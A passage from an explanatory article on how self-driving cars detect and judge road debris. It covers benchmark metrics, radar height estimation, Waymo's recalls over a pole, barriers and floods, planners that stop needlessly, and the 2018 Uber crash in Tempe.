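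Anomaly segmentation can miss a familiar object in the wrong place. A fallen tree across the road is dangerous because of where it lies, but as Huang and colleagues observe, it still belongs to a known class, vegetation. Mu and colleagues found the same weakness with traffic cones and bins standing in the lane. To correct it, they cut objects out of the backgrounds of street photographs, pasted them onto the road, and trained a detector on more than 6,000 of the resulting images. It did worse than a rival on very small, isolated obstacles, which they attribute to its reliance on the layout of the scene. Geometric detection would easily catch the tree but may miss something as low as a thin strip of tyre, so a car has good reason to run both methods.

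Another possibility is to ask a vision-language model what is wrong with the scene. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection*, Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues (2025) sample 25 frames from a ten-second clip and have one model describe the hazards in each. A second model lists the objects in the clip, and a language model compares the two lists and picks out the anomalies. A final step matches the descriptions to boxes in the image but skips any box less than 175 pixels wide or high. On a camera with 1,928 pixels across 60 degrees, like some of those on Nekrasov's test car, a 60 cm object would have to be within about 6 metres to appear that large. The method can't warn a car on a freeway, but it may help engineers search recordings for unusual hazards.

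### How the benchmarks keep score

Researchers usually report two numbers. Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector ranks anomalous points above normal ones. To calculate it, researchers sort all points by anomaly score, go down the list, note the precision each time an anomalous point appears, and average those values. For example, if two of five points are anomalous and the detector ranks them first and third, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so AP is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, or 100%.

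The false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the share of normal points that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set just low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous points. A lower FPR95 is better.

AP and FPR95 can rank detectors very differently. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the detector with the highest AP, 12.57%, had an FPR95 of 100%. It ranked some anomalous points very well but others so badly that catching 95% of all anomalous points meant flagging every normal point too. The detector with the lowest FPR95, 32.66%, had an AP of only 4.44%.

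### Results with lidar

Nekrasov and colleagues released the STU dataset in 2025 to test these methods on real lidar scans. Their car carried eight cameras and the 128-row lidar described above. They staged most of the debris. One person put objects such as buckets, chairs, ladders and a surfboard on a quiet road, two spotters watched for traffic, and a driver recorded the scene at no more than 50 km/h. If a vehicle approached, they stopped recording and removed the object. Only two of the 70 recordings with debris show objects the team came across in ordinary traffic, including a bucket on a highway.

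The team used 19 of these recordings for validation and kept the labels of the other 51 secret for testing. They made sure none of the objects appeared in the training data. Detectors only have to find objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points, so the 15 cm object at 100 metres would fail both criteria. The task is still hard because a scan contains about 100,000 points, and typically only a few dozen belong to debris.

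The first results were poor. The best detector was an ensemble of three separately trained networks, which uses disagreement between them as a sign of something unknown. On the test set, it had an AP of 5.17% and an FPR95 of 58.05%. AP fell from 8.49% for points between 10 and 20 metres away to 0.03% for those between 40 and 50 metres away. Nekrasov and colleagues also tried existing camera methods on the part of the validation scenes visible to the front camera. The best AP there was 37.12%, far above any lidar result, but these methods flagged at least 62% of normal points at 95% recall.

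Lidar detectors improved quickly in 2026:

| Detector | AP, validation | FPR95, validation | AP, test | FPR95, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks (2025) | 6.9% | 37.3% | 5.2% | 58.1% |
| Distance from known classes (Mosco) | 27.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% | 34.3% |
| Lidar with camera context (Zhang) | 35.7% | 10.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Training on raised road (Li) | 74.2% | 1.4% | 61.3% | 3.3% |

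The detector by Li and colleagues scores much higher than the others, and most of its lead seems to come from training on artificial bumps. Its AP on the validation set was 2.09% when they trained it on leftover objects such as bins and lamps instead, and 58.69% when they kept the bumps but removed the learned correction that gives the method its name.

Cameras have contributed less to these results than one might expect. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses images from eight cameras to adjust the lidar features by up to 10%. A version with the same extra layers but no images reached an AP of 32.99%, compared with 35.67% for the full system, although the paper credits the images with the improvement. When given images from a different place on the same drive, the full system still reached 34.96%. It seems to use the images mainly for general information about the surroundings rather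 than to detect the object itself. Without the 10% limit, AP fell to 18.43%.

These detectors are fast enough for a lidar that completes ten scans a second. Mosco's takes 38 milliseconds per scan and Zhang's about 46, although both were timed on powerful graphics cards.

STU contains only clear daytime scenes. Yan and colleagues' dataset of 12,661 scans adds night, cloud, rain and snow, and includes foam blocks, shopping carts and fallen signs. They also tested Mosco's detector, the one with the FPR95 of 32.66%, on this dataset, but they did not test Li's detector, which leads on STU.

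### Results with cameras

Camera benchmarks are older, and the best detectors now score close to the maximum on some of them. Lost and Found, from 2016, contains more than 2,000 stereo images of small obstacles on the road. Its creators wanted to detect hazards as small as 5 cm from 20 metres away. Shriram and colleagues report that the creators' geometric method did this accurately with few false alarms, but was limited at long range. SegmentMeIfYouCan followed in 2021, with one track for small obstacles on the road and another for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene.

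Scores on the obstacle track improved sharply within a year. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, a leading method from 2022 had an AP of 5.0% and an FPR95 of 12.7%, while one from 2023 reached 93.3% and 0.2%. The 2023 method judges whole regions of the image instead of isolated pixels. The latest results are only slightly better. *SAFe* (2026) reached 95.5% and 0.04%.

Scores are not this high on every road. On a larger and newer benchmark called ISSU, *SAFe* reports an AP of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 4.8% for obstacles in one set of images, after training on footage from elsewhere. For anomalies in general, the AP was 28.7% and the FPR95 was 20.4%. The method is also slow, taking 7.7 seconds per image. A car at 65 mph travels more than 220 metres in that time.

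### What the scores would mean on a drive

Even an FPR95 of a few percent can produce thousands of false points per scan, because a lidar measures so many points. Zhang and colleagues calculated the totals for the STU validation set, whose 1,960 scans contain 193.9 million points, including 87,499 that belong to debris. At 95% recall, their detector flags 20.55 million normal points. That is about 10,500 false points per scan, compared with about 42 correct ones, so only one flagged point in 250 is debris. At the 3.3% FPR95 that Li's detector achieved on the test set, a scan of 100,000 points would still contain about 3,300 false ones, or 33,000 every second.

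Before braking, a car would group these points into objects, discard the smallest groups, and check whether each object persisted from scan to scan. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how the points cluster, which FPR95 doesn't measure. Suppose that grouping left one false object per 1,000 scans. At ten scans a second, the car would have 36 false alarms an hour on a road with no debris. Reducing that to one every ten hours would require no more than one false object per 360,000 scans, unless tracking filtered out the rest.

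STU's object-level scores come closer to what a driver would experience. After grouping points into objects, Li and colleagues' method detected 25.6% of the debris objects in the test set. Combined with their other scores, this implies that about 40% of the objects it reported were real. The 2025 ensemble's figures are 16.8% and about 8%. Under the strict scoring, a detection counts only if it overlaps the true object by at least half, so one with a poor outline counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A planner might well have avoided some of the objects scored as missed. But debris is far more common in STU than on ordinary roads, where a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

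### Why a good score is not a safe car

A point-level score gives most weight to the objects that are easiest to see. The number of lidar points an object returns falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a chair that returns 250 points at 10 metres returns about 10 at 50 metres. If there is a chair at each distance and a detector finds every point of the near one and none of the far one, its recall is 96% (250 of 260 points), even though it missed the only chair the car had much time to avoid.

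*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that the standard camera benchmarks count only pixels on the road and pavement. A detector could therefore mistake every tree for an obstacle without lowering its score, although a planner might well react to a false obstacle at the roadside. The benchmarks also don't distinguish dangerous unknown objects from harmless ones. In STU, for example, balloons and pillows count as much as ladders.

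Finally, FPR95 is calculated at the threshold that catches 95% of the debris, but engineers have to choose a threshold in advance, without knowing which one will do that on a real road. Yan and colleagues simulated this by setting each detector's threshold on one group of scenes and applying it to another. They then divided the number of points that were both flagged and debris by the number that were either. The best detector scored 1.07%, so almost everything it flagged was something else.

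Planner-centred metrics address the first of these problems by weighting each error according to how much it changes the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed one in 2020. It runs the same planner twice, once with the true list of objects and once with the list that the detector produced. Each run gives a probability for every path the car might take. If P is the distribution from the true list and Q the one from the detector's list, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

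D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible paths x. D is zero if the detector's mistakes make no difference to the plan.

In a simplified example, the planner can either stay in the lane at the same speed or avoid the object. If a mattress is in the lane, a planner with the true list has a 90% probability of avoiding it. If the detector misses the mattress, that probability drops to 1%, and D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8. If the mattress is on the shoulder instead, a planner with the true list has only a 5% probability of making room for it, and missing it gives a D of about 0.04. Both misses involve the same number of lidar points, but D is more than 90 times as large for the mattress in the lane.

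The metric penalises false alarms in the same way. D is about 2.2 if the detector reports a nonexistent mattress in an empty lane, but almost zero if it reports one in a field beside the road.

However, D measures how much the plan changes, which may not match the harm that follows. A needless lane change on an empty freeway and one into the path of a truck could have the same D. To compare a miss with a false alarm, engineers would still have to weight each by the harm it causes, as with M and F in the braking threshold. The result also depends on the planner. If a planner ignores objects labelled "unknown", detecting the mattress doesn't change the path, so it doesn't improve the detector's score.

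## Judging whether an object is harmless

Once a detector finds something 40 centimetres high in the lane, the car has to estimate what would happen if it hit the object. Engineers call an object over-drivable if a car can pass over it without harm.

The harm depends on the object's mass, the car's speed, and whether the object is fixed in place. A loose object of mass m that a car hits at speed v and carries along gains kinetic energy of ½mv². At 65 mph, that is about 4 joules for an empty 10-gram bag and 4,200 joules for a bag holding 10 kilograms of rubble. At 5 mph, the bag of rubble gains only 25 joules. If the object is fixed to the ground, the car has to stop. A two-tonne car that hits a post at 5 mph must lose about 5,000 joules, more than the bag of rubble gains at 65 mph.

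*Multimodal Classification Network Guided Trajectory Planning for 4WIS Autonomous Parking* (Teng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such distinctions in a planner for parking in tight spaces. It sorts obstacles into those the car must avoid, those it can straddle, and those it can drive over, such as plastic bags and cardboard boxes. The planner straddles an object if it can, and limits the car's speed when driving over one. The speed limit reduces the harm from a mistake, since a cardboard box may be full of books. On a freeway, slowing to walking pace for every box would cause rear-end collisions.

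### Height, movement and the cars ahead

Height is the easiest property to measure. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) uses it to check whether a car's main perception system has missed anything. The paper defines a surface or object as traversable if the car can pass over or under it without harm, as it can with speed bumps and overhanging branches. Anything else is an obstacle.

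Buerkle and colleagues' software works upwards from the lowest row of lidar points. It treats neighbouring points as road while the slope between them stays below about 5 degrees, and a steeper slope as the start of a possible obstacle. It then scores points 0 if they are on the road or high enough for the car to pass underneath, and 1 if they are clearly between those levels. For points just above the road, the score depends on the slope. Two neural networks help with these ambiguous points, but they can't remove a point that the height rule has scored as a clear obstacle. The researchers report a miss rate below 0.2% and a false alarm rate below 2%.

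If a car identifies obstacles by height alone, it treats an empty bag 40 centimetres high the same as a concrete block of that height. This is safe, but it makes the car brake for bags. The car can also miss dangerous low objects, because a plank with nails in it may be no higher than a harmless strip of rubber.

Movement in the wind is better evidence of mass. A wind of 5 metres per second exerts a force of about 1.5 newtons on a bag with a frontal area of 0.1 square metres. This is about 15 times the weight of the empty 10-gram bag, so the bag blows away. It is only 1.5% of the weight of the bag of rubble, which stays where it is. An object that tumbles and changes direction with the gusts is probably light. But an object that lies still may be light too, if it is wet, caught on something or out of the wind. Movement can also mislead, because a rolling ball does little damage to a car but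 a child may be running after it.

Other drivers' behaviour also helps show whether an object is solid. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and that drivers go straight over 80% of empty bags but only 10% of solid objects. If the driver ahead goes straight over it, the probability that it is solid falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. That is below the 17% threshold in the earlier freeway example, so the car should drive on. If a second driver does the same, the probability falls to 1.5%. This assumes that the two drivers decided independently, but the first vehicle may have hidden the object from the second driver. A truck can also pass safely over a block that would tear open the underside of a car.

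Camera images can suggest what an object is made of, since crinkled plastic and tyre tread have distinctive textures, but they show only its surface. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for potholes. Its system gives a picture of each pothole to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, which rates the severity as low, medium or high. A formula combines this rating with the pothole's size and position to give a risk score. The paper calls the rating perceived severity because the model works only from a colour image and doesn't measure depth. A deep hole full of muddy water could easily look like a shallow puddle.

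### How radar separates a plate or a bridge from a stopped car

A stopped car, a bridge and a steel plate over a trench can all look to a radar like a stationary metal object straight ahead. An autonomous car can drive under the bridge and over the plate, but it must brake for the stopped car. Many automotive radars measure distance and speed well but have too few vertically stacked antennas to measure height. Guard rails and tunnel walls also cause false alarms, which are hard to filter out because they last for several scans, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021). Automatic emergency braking tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, are unlikely to reveal these errors because the test rules require a clear area 3 metres to each side of the car and 30 metres ahead.

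Reflections from the road offer a way to estimate height. A radar wave can travel straight to an object or bounce off the road on the way. If the radar is at height h_s, the object at height h_t and the distance between them d, the second route is longer by approximately

Δ = 2h_s h_t / d.

The two waves reinforce each other when they arrive in step, which makes the echo strong, and partly cancel when they arrive out of step. As the car approaches, d shrinks and Δ grows, so the echo alternately strengthens and fades. It goes through one full cycle each time Δ grows by one wavelength, which is about 3.9 millimetres for a 77 GHz car radar. The table shows what happens as a car with its radar 50 centimetres above the road drives from 100 to 50 metres away.

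| Object | Height of the reflecting part | Δ at 100 m | Δ at 50 m | Cycles in the echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 m | 50 mm | 100 mm | about 13 |
| Stopped car | 50 cm | 5 mm | 10 mm | about 1.3 |
| Steel plate | 2 cm | 0.2 mm | 0.4 mm | about 0.05 |

A rapidly fluctuating echo therefore indicates a bridge, and a slowly fluctuating one indicates a stopped car. The plate's echo hardly fluctuates and stays weak at long range, because the bounce reverses the wave and, for an object at road level, the waves from the two routes nearly cancel. Diewald, Klappstein and colleagues (2011) used this pattern to identify bridges in data from a real car radar in *Radar-interference-based bridge identification for collision avoidance systems*. In practice the pattern is messier than in the table, because a car reflects from its bumper, number plate and bodywork at once.

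At short range, a radar can measure Δ directly. Rearranging the formula then gives the height, h_t = Δd/(2h_s). Laribi, Hahn and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Novel Target-Height Estimation Approach Using Radar-Wave Multipath Propagation for Automotive Applications*, with a radar 56 centimetres above the ground and a metal reflector 2 to 5 metres away. With the reflector 29 centimetres high and 4 metres away, the two routes differ by only 8 centimetres, so the echoes merged into a single peak. The team separated them with an algorithm that models the signal as a sum of pure tones and searches for the tones that fit it best.

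The average error was 3 centimetres with the reflector at a height of 29 centimetres, and 1 centimetre at 60 centimetres. It rose to 35 centimetres at 1.44 metres, because the formula assumes that the distance is much greater than the heights. Nearly all the errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates for an object on the road.

These results apply to parking, not to freeways. At 50 metres, Δ for the 29-centimetre reflector would be only 6.5 millimetres, and a 1-millimetre error in Δ would change the estimated height by about 4.5 centimetres. The test also used a single reflector designed to return a strong echo, while real objects return many weaker ones.

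*Enhanced Radar Perception via Multi-Task Learning* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to estimate height from radar and camera data. Its average error was 0.25 metres, compared with 1.69 metres for an earlier method, but most of the radar points belonged to no labelled object and had a correct height of zero. For points on labelled objects, the average error was 0.66 metres, too large to distinguish a flat plate from a knee-high block.

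A network can also classify the echo without estimating height. For *DeepHybrid*, Cozma, Morgan and colleagues (2022) drove a radar-equipped car towards parked cars, moving pedestrian and cyclist dummies, and metal objects small enough to drive over, including a drinks can. Reflection strength alone gave an average accuracy of 61.4% across the four classes. The radar spectrum, which shows how the echo is spread over distance and speed, gave 84.2%, and the two together gave 89.9%. Strength is a poor guide on its own because a small piece of metal at the right angle can return a strong echo.

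*Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (Tatarchenko and Rambach, 2023) added recordings from ordinary roads and a class for objects the car can drive under. The best version of its classifier correctly labelled 98% of the samples from cars, 96% from objects the car can drive under and 90% from objects it can drive over. Some of the remaining errors wouldn't affect the driving. In one example, a simpler version mistook a manhole cover for something the car could drive under, but the car could have driven on either way.

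Both studies classify each radar measurement separately, but a car takes many as it approaches an object. *Real-Time RCS Extracted Features for Over-ridable Object Classification* (Nebhwani and Dashpute, 2022) uses the change in reflection strength over successive measurements to distinguish objects on the ground from obstacles and prevent false braking. These methods don't help much with a plastic bag. Both a bag and a heavy wooden beam may return almost no echo, so a weak echo doesn't show that an object is safe to hit.

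### The utility pole with a low damage score

Waymo's software explicitly estimates how much damage an object could do. This became public through a crash in Phoenix on 21 May 2024, when a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car had some damage. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted, such a collision could happen if four conditions were all true:

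1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. No other object near the pole would have made the car keep away.

So the car could detect a pole and still hit it because the software scored the pole as unlikely to do much damage. The report doesn't explain how the software calculates the score or why a pole could get a low one. The score may have relied on appearance or the strength of the radar echo, neither of which shows that a pole is fixed in the ground. A wooden pole could score low on these cues because it is narrow and wood reflects radar weakly.

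The list also shows that the damage score was only one of several safeguards. Either a road edge on the map or a parked car beside the pole would have prevented the crash. But these safeguards can easily fail together. An alley often has no kerb to map, its poles may stand where cars drive, and a car pulling over there has to move towards them.

Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles. It changed how the cars respond to poles and added the missing road edges to its maps. All the cars had both updates by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. With the map, a car can avoid permanent objects even if the damage score is wrong, but the map won't show a steel beam that has just fallen off a truck.

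### Chains and gates

Eight days before the Phoenix crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The agency cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles, which it had already updated.

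NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barriers or to how it responded after detecting them. These explanations call for different remedies. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to return few lidar points, so the car may not detect it in time. Or the car may detect the chain but treat it as something light, because a chain swaying in the wind can look much like a ribbon. A car can drive through a ribbon without damage, but a chain is usually fixed at both ends. Even a ribbon may be there to close the road, which is a separate reason to stop.

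The update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, according to the report, which gives no rate before or after the update. Waymo installed the new software between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last collision happened during this period, on 11 December, so we can't tell from the date whether the car had the update.

### Flooded roads

Water is even harder to judge, because a car can drive through a shallow puddle but a deep flood can carry it away. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from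 high water in the city on 4 April.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for deep floodwater on faster roads but not stop. Slowing is often a good compromise when a car is unsure about debris, since halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. It helps much less in deep water, because a flood can sweep away a slow car too.

The car's cameras and lidar can't reliably measure the depth of muddy water, but a detailed map could in principle help the car estimate it. Still water is level, so if its edge is 50 centimetres higher than the lowest point of the road on the map, the water there is about 50 centimetres deep. But the map wouldn't show a strong current or a section of road that the flood had washed away.

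Waymo's first remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather where they were likely to meet floods on faster roads. A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. One passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her taxi got stuck in water twice, and between those incidents drove into a flooded road at normal speed (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). If so, the car may not have recognised the flood at all, which would be a different failure from the one in the recall.

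By September, Waymo had updated its software to better detect floodwater and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the company resumed service in the city that month and opened it to everyone in October.

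When heavy rain hit San Francisco on 18 November, one Waymo car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another sat disabled on a flooded street, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as apparently "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. Neither report gives the water's depth. If it was shallow, stopping was the opposite error to the one in San Antonio, but if it was deep, the cars were right not to go on, although they should have stopped somewhere else.

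Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day and again on 23 November, this time before the forecast storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service prevents both errors, but it also cancels trips on streets that stay dry.

### Needless stops for objects beside the road

A car can also overestimate the danger from objects that aren't in its way. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a study led from the University of California, Irvine, searched for this error in three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. The researchers first defined situations in which a car has no good reason to stop or give up a manoeuvre, for example when every box and bicycle nearby is off the road. Their software then varied the objects' positions and other properties within those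 limits, measured how close each variation came to changing the planner's decision, and used the closest ones as starting points for further tests.

The search started from 11,912 scenes and found nine flaws, at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles completely off the road left a car stuck on an empty street or in front of an empty intersection.

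In these cases the planner had the objects' correct positions, so better detection wouldn't have helped. One planner kept the same safety margin from every stationary object, whatever it was made of. If the margins on both sides left a gap narrower than the car, the planner treated the lane as blocked.

Commercial planners may not have the same flaws, but Wan and colleagues suspect a similar flaw in a Waymo car that was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, which suggests the planner was at fault, but Waymo published no explanation.

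A damage score could reduce needless stops by allowing a smaller margin around an empty box than around a post. However, the car would have less protection when the score is wrong, as it was for the pole in Phoenix. A safer rule would shrink the margin only when several independent cues, such as movement in the wind and the behaviour of other drivers, all indicate that the object is light.

### Ranking hazards with vision-language models

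Vision-language models could in principle make such judgements from general knowledge, because they have learned from text that mattresses are soft and anvils are heavy. In a system by Shriram and colleagues, a small vision-language model describes the hazards in a video clip. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, ranks them from most to least hazardous, then drops any that are missing from a separate list of the objects in the clip.

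The ranking relies entirely on the written descriptions, so if the first model writes "bag on the road", the language model can't check whether the bag is moving or how far away it is. The instructions also define a hazard as anything that blocks the road and give debris as an example, which encourages the first model to report harmless bags.

Shriram and colleagues tested the system on 200 short clips for which people had written descriptions of the hazards. They converted the system's descriptions and the human ones into vectors and measured their similarity, counting a score above 0.80 as a successful detection. The average score was 0.39. In several clips the system returned nothing, either because the first model missed the hazard or because the language model didn't rate it as dangerous enough. For these empty results alone to bring the average down to 0.39, about half the clips would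 have had to score zero, even if the rest had scored only 0.80.

Some of the low scores reflect sensible decisions. In one clip, the system lost marks for ignoring a small piece of debris on an exit ramp, even though the car stayed on the freeway. The score also measures only how well the descriptions match, not whether the ranking is right, so a system that ranked a paper cup above a concrete block could still score well by describing both accurately. The models were also small and far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

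*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adapts a vision-language model to estimate the probability of a collision from driving video, and the result can help train a driving system. But the probability doesn't measure how much harm the collision would do. If a car has a 90% chance of hitting an empty bag and a 5% chance of hitting a post, a system that considers only the probabilities will steer away from the bag. It also has to estimate the damage from each collision to choose correctly. If hitting the bag does 1 unit of damage and hitting the post does 1,000, the expected damage is 0.9 for the bag and 50 for the post, so the car should avoid the post even if that means hitting the bag.

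## Deciding in time to stop

Each new camera frame or lidar scan tells the car more about an object, but the car gets closer while it waits. If it travels at speed v, takes a time t to decide, and then brakes at a constant deceleration a, it stops after a distance

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, a car braking firmly at 6 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop. Each tenth of a second before the brakes come on adds 2.9 metres. Waiting for five lidar scans at ten scans a second adds about 14.5 metres, bringing the total to about 85 metres, well beyond the 50-metre range within which the STU benchmark tests debris detectors. With the same half-second delay, a car can stop within 50 metres only at about 48 mph or less.

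A short delay can also make a collision much worse. Suppose a car on the freeway would have stopped just short of a concrete block. If it starts braking a tenth of a second later, it hits the block at 13 mph, and with a half-second delay it hits at 30 mph. The impact speed rises this quickly because a braking car loses nearly half its speed in the last fifth of the stopping distance.

### Waiting for several frames to agree

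Suppose a detector flags 90% of solid objects and 1% of harmless ones in each frame, and its errors are independent across frames. The car could brake after one alarm or wait for several.

| Rule for braking | Solid objects caught | Harmless objects that cause braking |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm in one frame | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Five alarms in five frames | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least three alarms in five frames | 99% | about 1 in 100,000 |

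Requiring all five frames to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses four out of ten solid objects. Requiring three of the five to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than using a single frame, and its only disadvantage is that the decision takes longer.

In practice, errors often repeat from frame to frame. If half of the detector's false alarms have a lasting cause, such as the shape of a bag or a guard rail that reflects radar, then 1 in 200 harmless objects sets off an alarm in every frame. Waiting for more frames cannot reduce the false alarm rate below that. Misses repeat too. A network that labels a strip of tyre as road in one frame will probably do so in the next four.

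Counting alarms also depends on tracking. If the tracker treats an object as new halfway through, the count starts again.

The car can shorten its stopping distance by braking gently while it confirms a hazard. Suppose confirmation takes one second at 65 mph. If the car holds its speed for that second and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 99 metres to stop. If it instead brakes at 2 m/s² during that second, it needs 89 metres, which recovers about a third of the distance lost to waiting. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by only 4.5 mph, less than half the typical slowdown in the Tesla phantom-braking cases, which caused no known crashes.

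### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Uber's automated driving system was in control, with a test operator in the driver's seat. The system had repeatedly discarded its tracking history of her and then delayed braking by design.

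The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal was usually to follow its lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

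The last column of this timeline is a rough calculation, from the recorded speeds, of the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What happened | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her first | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detected her as a new object, with no history | 2.0 |
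| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | New class, history lost | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Class unchanged, so some history was available | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane | History lost at each change | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | New class, history lost | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Class unchanged | 4.2 |
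| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | History lost; the car planned to steer around her | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | History lost; steering around her was no longer possible, and "action suppression" began | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ended; an alert sounded and the car planned a gradual slowdown | Too late to stop |
| 0.02 | | | The operator took the steering wheel | |

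The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for a gentle stop. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 4 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, in the three seconds before the software first classed her as a bicycle. Each time the software changed her class, it discarded the evidence of that movement.

Keeping Herzberg's history might not have been enough. Whenever her classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It also assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it never did with her.

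Uber had introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator got no alert at the start of this delay. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked up to those limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed only gradually.

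When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken 8.4 m/s² of braking, which was above Uber's limit but within the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the Volvo could reach on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed. Removing only the one-second pause would have helped far less, because Uber's limits would still have applied. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained, so the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

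Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving. The Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brake module couldn't prioritise between commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found in a track test with a dummy that a standard XC90 could avoid the collision or slow down significantly.

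Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its failure to prevent automation complacency, people's tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be reasonable in a system under development. But it found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was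 unavoidable had increased the risk.

### What Uber changed, and what the first report got wrong

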